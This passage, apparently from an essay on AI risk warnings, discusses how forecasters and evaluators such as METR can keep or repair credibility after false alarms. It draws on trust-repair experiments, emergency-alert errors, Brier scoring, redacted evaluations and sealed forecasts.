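Experiments on AI warnings have not yet tested the cry-wolf effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares attendees' views before and after a single talk at Harvard in March 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Data for*, describes an online experiment in which 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Neither study includes a source that has already been wrong. To measure the effect, researchers would need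 to give people several warnings from one source, some of them false, and then measure how people respond to the next one, as the icy roads experiment did with its computer program.

The end of 2027 may provide a natural test of whether one group's missed date lowers the credibility of other sources. If AI has not greatly sped up research across the industry by then, people who know *AI 2027* mainly by its title will think it failed. Pollsters could ask a group of people now how much they would believe a new acceleration warning from the *AI 2027* team, from a company and from an outside evaluator such as METR, then ask the same people again in January 2028. If belief fell only for the *AI 2027* team, people would be judging each source separately. If it fell for all three, the missed date would also have lowered the credibility of sources that never gave that date.

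## Keeping and repairing credibility after a wrong warning

A wrong warning can make people doubt the warner's competence, if they think she misread the evidence, or her honesty, if they think she didn't believe what she said. Officials who doubt only her competence can ask someone else to interpret her data, but if they doubt her honesty, they can't rely on the data either, especially when nobody else has seen it. She can't count on people assuming she made an honest mistake. In Trainor and colleagues' tornado survey, about a third of respondents defined a false alarm as a warning without just cause.

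### Apology, denial and silence

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested what a person should say after each kind of failure. In the study, 200 students imagined they were hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed job interview. The recruiter told the applicant that people at her old firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. For some students, the accusation was that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and for others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized, accepting responsibility and promising it wouldn't happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

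The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7. The pilot figures come from 71 other students, who rated her just before and just after the accusation.

| Accusation | Before it (pilot) | After it (pilot) | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| She broke them on purpose | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

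Denial worked much better than apology against the charge of dishonesty. Against the charge of incompetence, apology did slightly better, but with about 50 students in each group, the gap of 0.34 could easily be chance. The apology had a clearer effect on how honest she seemed, which students rated at 5.32 out of 7 after an apology and 4.27 after a denial. They rated her competence almost the same either way. Apologizing for a mistake therefore seems to work by showing that a person admits mistakes.

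Kim and colleagues think the results depend on how much people infer from a single failure. Even good accountants sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does limited damage. But most people believe that only a dishonest accountant would falsify a return, so a single confession is enough to convince them that the accountant is dishonest.

Denying a charge of dishonesty can backfire if the charge is later proven, as the second experiment, with 444 students, showed. After the film, students read a ruling from the state accounting board that found the applicant guilty or innocent. When the board found her guilty of the deliberate offense, their willingness to hire her averaged 4.07 if she had apologized and 2.82 if she had denied it. When the board cleared her, the averages were 4.38 after an apology and 5.67 after a denial. A warner who exaggerated on purpose therefore gains from denying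 it only as long as the evidence, such as her notes, stays private. One who didn't exaggerate should say so plainly, because apologizing for a lie she never told would also reduce trust in her.

The effect of an apology also depends on where it places the blame. In Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), *When More Blame is Better than Less*, 189 students watched the same kind of interview, but the applicant always apologized, blaming either herself or something else. Blaming herself restored more trust after a failure of competence but less after a failure of honesty. A forecaster who made an honest mistake would probably do better with "I gave too much weight to one test" than with "the company's data misled me", provided the first is true.

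Silence did poorly in both cases. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, ran two experiments in two countries on people who would neither confirm nor deny an accusation. Like an apology, silence did nothing to clear them of guilt, and like a denial, it gave no sign that they would do better next time. This is a problem for someone whose confidentiality agreement lets them say only "I can't discuss that." Before giving a warning, they could ask the company for the right to say later if it turned out to be wrong, and to explain why in general terms.

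### From a job applicant to an institution

The students knew the applicant for a few minutes and lost nothing if they misjudged her. A government may have dealt with an agency for years, and the agency's opponents have reason to keep an old mistake in the news. Kim and colleagues deliberately studied new relationships, and they cite earlier work in which denial restored cooperation better than admission when the parties had dealt with each other for longer. Trust is also generally harder to repair with a group than with one person. Apology worked better than denial in some experiments about companies that had behaved unethically, and worse in others.

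Unlike a job applicant, an institution can also dismiss people, change its rules or accept outside supervision. The experiments tested none of these measures. But neither apology nor denial fully restored trust in the applicant, so an institution would probably need such measures as well.

The largest difference is that a predicted event can fail to happen even when the forecaster made no mistake. If she gives a 30% chance of a doubling and none comes, that alone gives her nothing to apologize for. An apology would suggest that 30% was the wrong figure, which a single outcome can't establish. She should first check whether she made a mistake, such as misreading a test or trusting a faulty data set.

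The accusation in every version of the film concerned the same misfiled return. Students reacted differently because they heard different reasons for it, so whoever explains an error first may strongly influence how much trust it destroys.

### What agencies did after false alerts

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent an alert to phones across the state saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Staff knew within minutes that no missile was coming, but the correction did not reach phones until 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had no cancellation message ready, and staff called the federal emergency agency to discuss sending one. In the meantime, they posted the correction on social media. Governor David Ige, who later admitted that he hadn't known his Twitter password, posted it 17 minutes after the alert.

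Officials said that day that an employee had pushed the wrong button during a shift change. At the end of the month, federal investigators reported that he had sent the alert deliberately because he mistook a drill for a real attack. Both accounts describe failures of competence, but a changing account also gives people reason to question officials' honesty. The head of the agency resigned, and the state dismissed the employee. The agency began requiring two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance.

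On December 4, 2025, the US Geological Survey's automatic earthquake warning system falsely reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. The Survey withdrew the alert, said that no such earthquake had happened and began to investigate. People could tell for themselves that the correction was right, because the ground wasn't shaking.

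In July 2025, some phones in New Zealand kept sounding for the same tsunami alerts. The country's National Emergency Management Agency had published an account of the cause by August 25, less than four weeks later. This followed its internal advice to explain clearly why a false alarm occurred. But the agency hadn't counted the complaints, so it had little basis for judging whether the explanation had satisfied people.

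Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses* goes further than the agency's advice, claiming that people who understand why a single false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. That is plausible and fits the experiments on apology, but the note cites no test of it. No one seems to have surveyed the same people about any of these three agencies before and after its error. The survey of Hawaii's residents came after the alert, so it can't show how far their trust had fallen.

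To avoid a delay like Hawaii's, someone who sends an acceleration warning can write the correction at the same time and decide who would send it. The correction should go to everyone who received the warning, through the same channel. Hawaii's corrections on social media reached only some of the people who had received the shelter alert on their phones.

### Why a stated probability protects an honest warner

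If only one of ten warnings is followed by the event it warned of, a critic can fairly point to the other nine. That record is poor for someone who claimed to be nearly certain each time, but it is what we should expect from someone who gave each event a 10% chance. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes these stated probabilities into account. It counts an event that happens as 1 and an event that doesn't as 0, squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, and averages the results. Zero is a perfect score, and higher scores are worse.

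| Probability stated all ten times | Squared gap for the one event | Squared gap for each of the nine non-events | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The score also rewards honesty. If the real chance of an event is p and the warner states q, her score is worse on average by (q − p)² than if she had stated p. Calling a 10% chance 90% adds 0.8², or 0.64, which takes her average score from 0.09 to 0.73. Exaggerating may win her more attention, but it will worsen her record on average.

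The bottom row of the table shows a serious limitation of the Brier score: it treats missed warnings and false alarms alike, although a missed warning may do a hundred times as much harm. Someone who dismisses the danger every time scores 0.10, almost as well as the honest warner, but anyone who believed him would have been unprepared for the one real event. Anyone who knew only the base rate could score 0.09 by saying 10% every time, so that is the fair baseline for judging a forecaster. One who said 60% before the event and 5% on the other nine occasions would do better, scoring 0.018.

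A single quiet outcome is barely evidence against a warner who said 10%, but several in a row can be strong evidence against one who gave higher figures. Suppose she gave four independent warnings at 50% and nothing happened after any of them. The chance of that was about 6% if 50% was the right figure each time, and about 66% if the right figure was 10%. An observer who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now be about 91% sure that she exaggerated.

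That calculation fails if the warnings aren't independent. A holder might warn four times about one company, each time assuming that the company's test scores measure research ability. If that assumption is wrong, all four warnings fail, and they should count against her as little more than one mistake. She should say beforehand that the warnings share an assumption, because saying so afterwards will sound like an excuse.

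A forecaster who warns of rare events builds a track record slowly. After 20 forecasts of 10%, the chance that none of the events has happened is 12% if the forecasts are accurate and 36% if the true figure is 5%. Twenty forecasts without an event would therefore be only weak evidence that her forecasts were twice the true risk, and at one forecast a year they would take two decades. She can learn more quickly from smaller questions that are answered within months, such as a model's next score on a stated index. A good record on these would show that she is careful with probabilities, but not that she would recognize runaway progress, which nobody has yet seen.

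In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment with icy roads, stating a probability slightly raised trust, so it may help even before a forecaster has a track record. But the people with the best evidence may not be free to make forecasts in public. In describing how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) lists forecasting on public prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as an easy mistake for staff who might have inside knowledge. A well-informed bet can reveal what the person knows. For the same reason, METR warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to something. Outsiders therefore can't treat an evaluator's silence about a company as a sign that all is well there.

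### Letting outsiders see the evidence

Someone who can't publish her evidence can show it to a person her audience trusts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help people with harmful aims, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions with whatever evidence they can share. Anthropic says the evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company.

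The weakness is that the audience now has to trust the evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator like METR wasn't lying, but they could judge its scientific reasoning for themselves. She adds that if evaluators published only verdicts, a company could more easily get away with hiring a friendly one. Six weeks after her article, METR, where she works, published its assessment of Anthropic but left out most of the best evidence behind it.

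In a letter of December 4 titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to give a House of Commons committee the full report (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to his concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

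Confidential disclosure to a committee seems a sensible compromise, because its members have a duty to the public and no stake in the company. But they may need technical help to understand the material, and sharing it with more people makes a leak more likely. They would also have to ask other politicians to trust their reading of evidence that stays secret. Byrne's reaction suggests that a refusal can damage trust in a company's motives even when the reason for it is genuine.

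### Saying what is missing

Someone who can't reveal information can still say that she has left it out and whether her conclusions depend on it. METR does this regularly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but had asked only for minor changes. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed the kinds of material METR had removed, including long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

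For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. Readers of this kind of disclosure learn how much to discount a conclusion, but not whether the missing evidence would support or weaken it.

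These notes also depend on the reviewer's judgment, as METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions. Participants could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

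However, until a company approved the release of its own information, it could have left the trial without the public knowing. Readers can see that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and withdrew after seeing its results. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is. Requiring the evaluator to name every participant at the start would fix this, though some companies might then refuse to take part.

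A note can also leave out whether the secrecy was justified. In an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR said that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence and that METR hadn't considered whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

### Sealed forecasts and conditions for withdrawal

Someone whose forecast would reveal secrets can commit to it now and release it later. She writes down the forecast with its date and probability, runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. Changing one word of the file would produce a different string, so when she releases the forecast, anyone can check that she hasn't altered it. She also adds random text to the file before hashing it, so that a rival can't identify the forecast by testing likely guesses against the string.

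The string proves that she wrote the forecast in time, but not that it was her only one. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, so someone could seal all eight and later open the set that came true. A trusted body could prevent this by keeping a numbered register and requiring people to open every forecast on its due date. Even then, a government can't act on a forecast while it is sealed, so sealing can only make the holder's next warning more credible.

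She can also say in advance what would make her withdraw the warning. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and she promises to withdraw that claim if the company's next two models fall back to the old trend. If that would happen 10% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, seeing it should lower her estimate to 28%, and not seeing it should raise her estimate to 84%. She would learn almost nothing from a condition that was about equally likely either way, however rigorous it sounded.

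Conditions for withdrawing a warning have weaknesses too. A warner can choose one that will never be met, or one that only the company can check. The company might then delay a strong model until the warning has lapsed. A warner who withdraws her warning when the condition is met may still be mocked for changing her mind, although people who read the condition will know she kept her word.

### Publishing mistakes and unwelcome results

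An organization that reviews its own errors in public gives outsiders some evidence of its honesty. METR (2026) described two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. AI companies trust METR with their secrets, so it had a reason to keep quiet. Still, mistakes that did little harm are the easiest to publish, and a detailed account of a wrong conclusion about a company would be a harder test of its honesty.

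In notes on how it presents research, METR (2025) described how readers misunderstood its earlier paper measuring the length of tasks AI could complete. Many thought the findings applied to all tasks, but METR had meant software tasks that a program can grade. The paper discussed this distinction at length, though METR wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post.

METR applied the lesson to its 2025 trial of programmers, who took longer with AI than without it. METR expected people to share the main chart on its own, so it put the most important context in the chart's title and subtitle. It had also considered a title about programmers overestimating their speed-up. The evidence for that was stronger, and many METR staff suspected that the slowdown wouldn't hold for later models. But if METR had left the slowdown out of the title, it would have been choosing what readers learned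 based on staff beliefs that might have been wrong. Many of the staff were worried about rapid AI progress, so publishing a prominent result that seemed to suggest slower progress is better evidence of honesty than any statement of principle.

METR tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full report, because otherwise someone less informed will write the short version. A holder should do the same, and include the probability even in the one-sentence version. METR accepts that preferring accuracy sometimes means giving up influence. A careful warning may get less attention than an exaggerated one, and the trust-repair experiments give no evidence that audiences will notice the difference before an error is discovered.

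Fear of another error can also make a warner too cautious to be useful. If she says that AI has sped up progress by "somewhere between 1 and 5 times", she will almost certainly be right, but a government will learn very little. Forecasters have a scoring rule that discourages this. For a range that should contain the truth 80% of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. If the true speed-up is 2, a range of 1 to 5 gets a penalty of 4 and a range of 1.5 to 2.5 gets a penalty of 1. The narrower range does worse only if the truth lies more than 0.3 outside it. Someone with weak data should still give a wide range and accept the penalty, because narrowing the range without better evidence won't reduce the penalty on average. The rule also requires a true figure, and for AI acceleration the best available answer may itself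 be a range.
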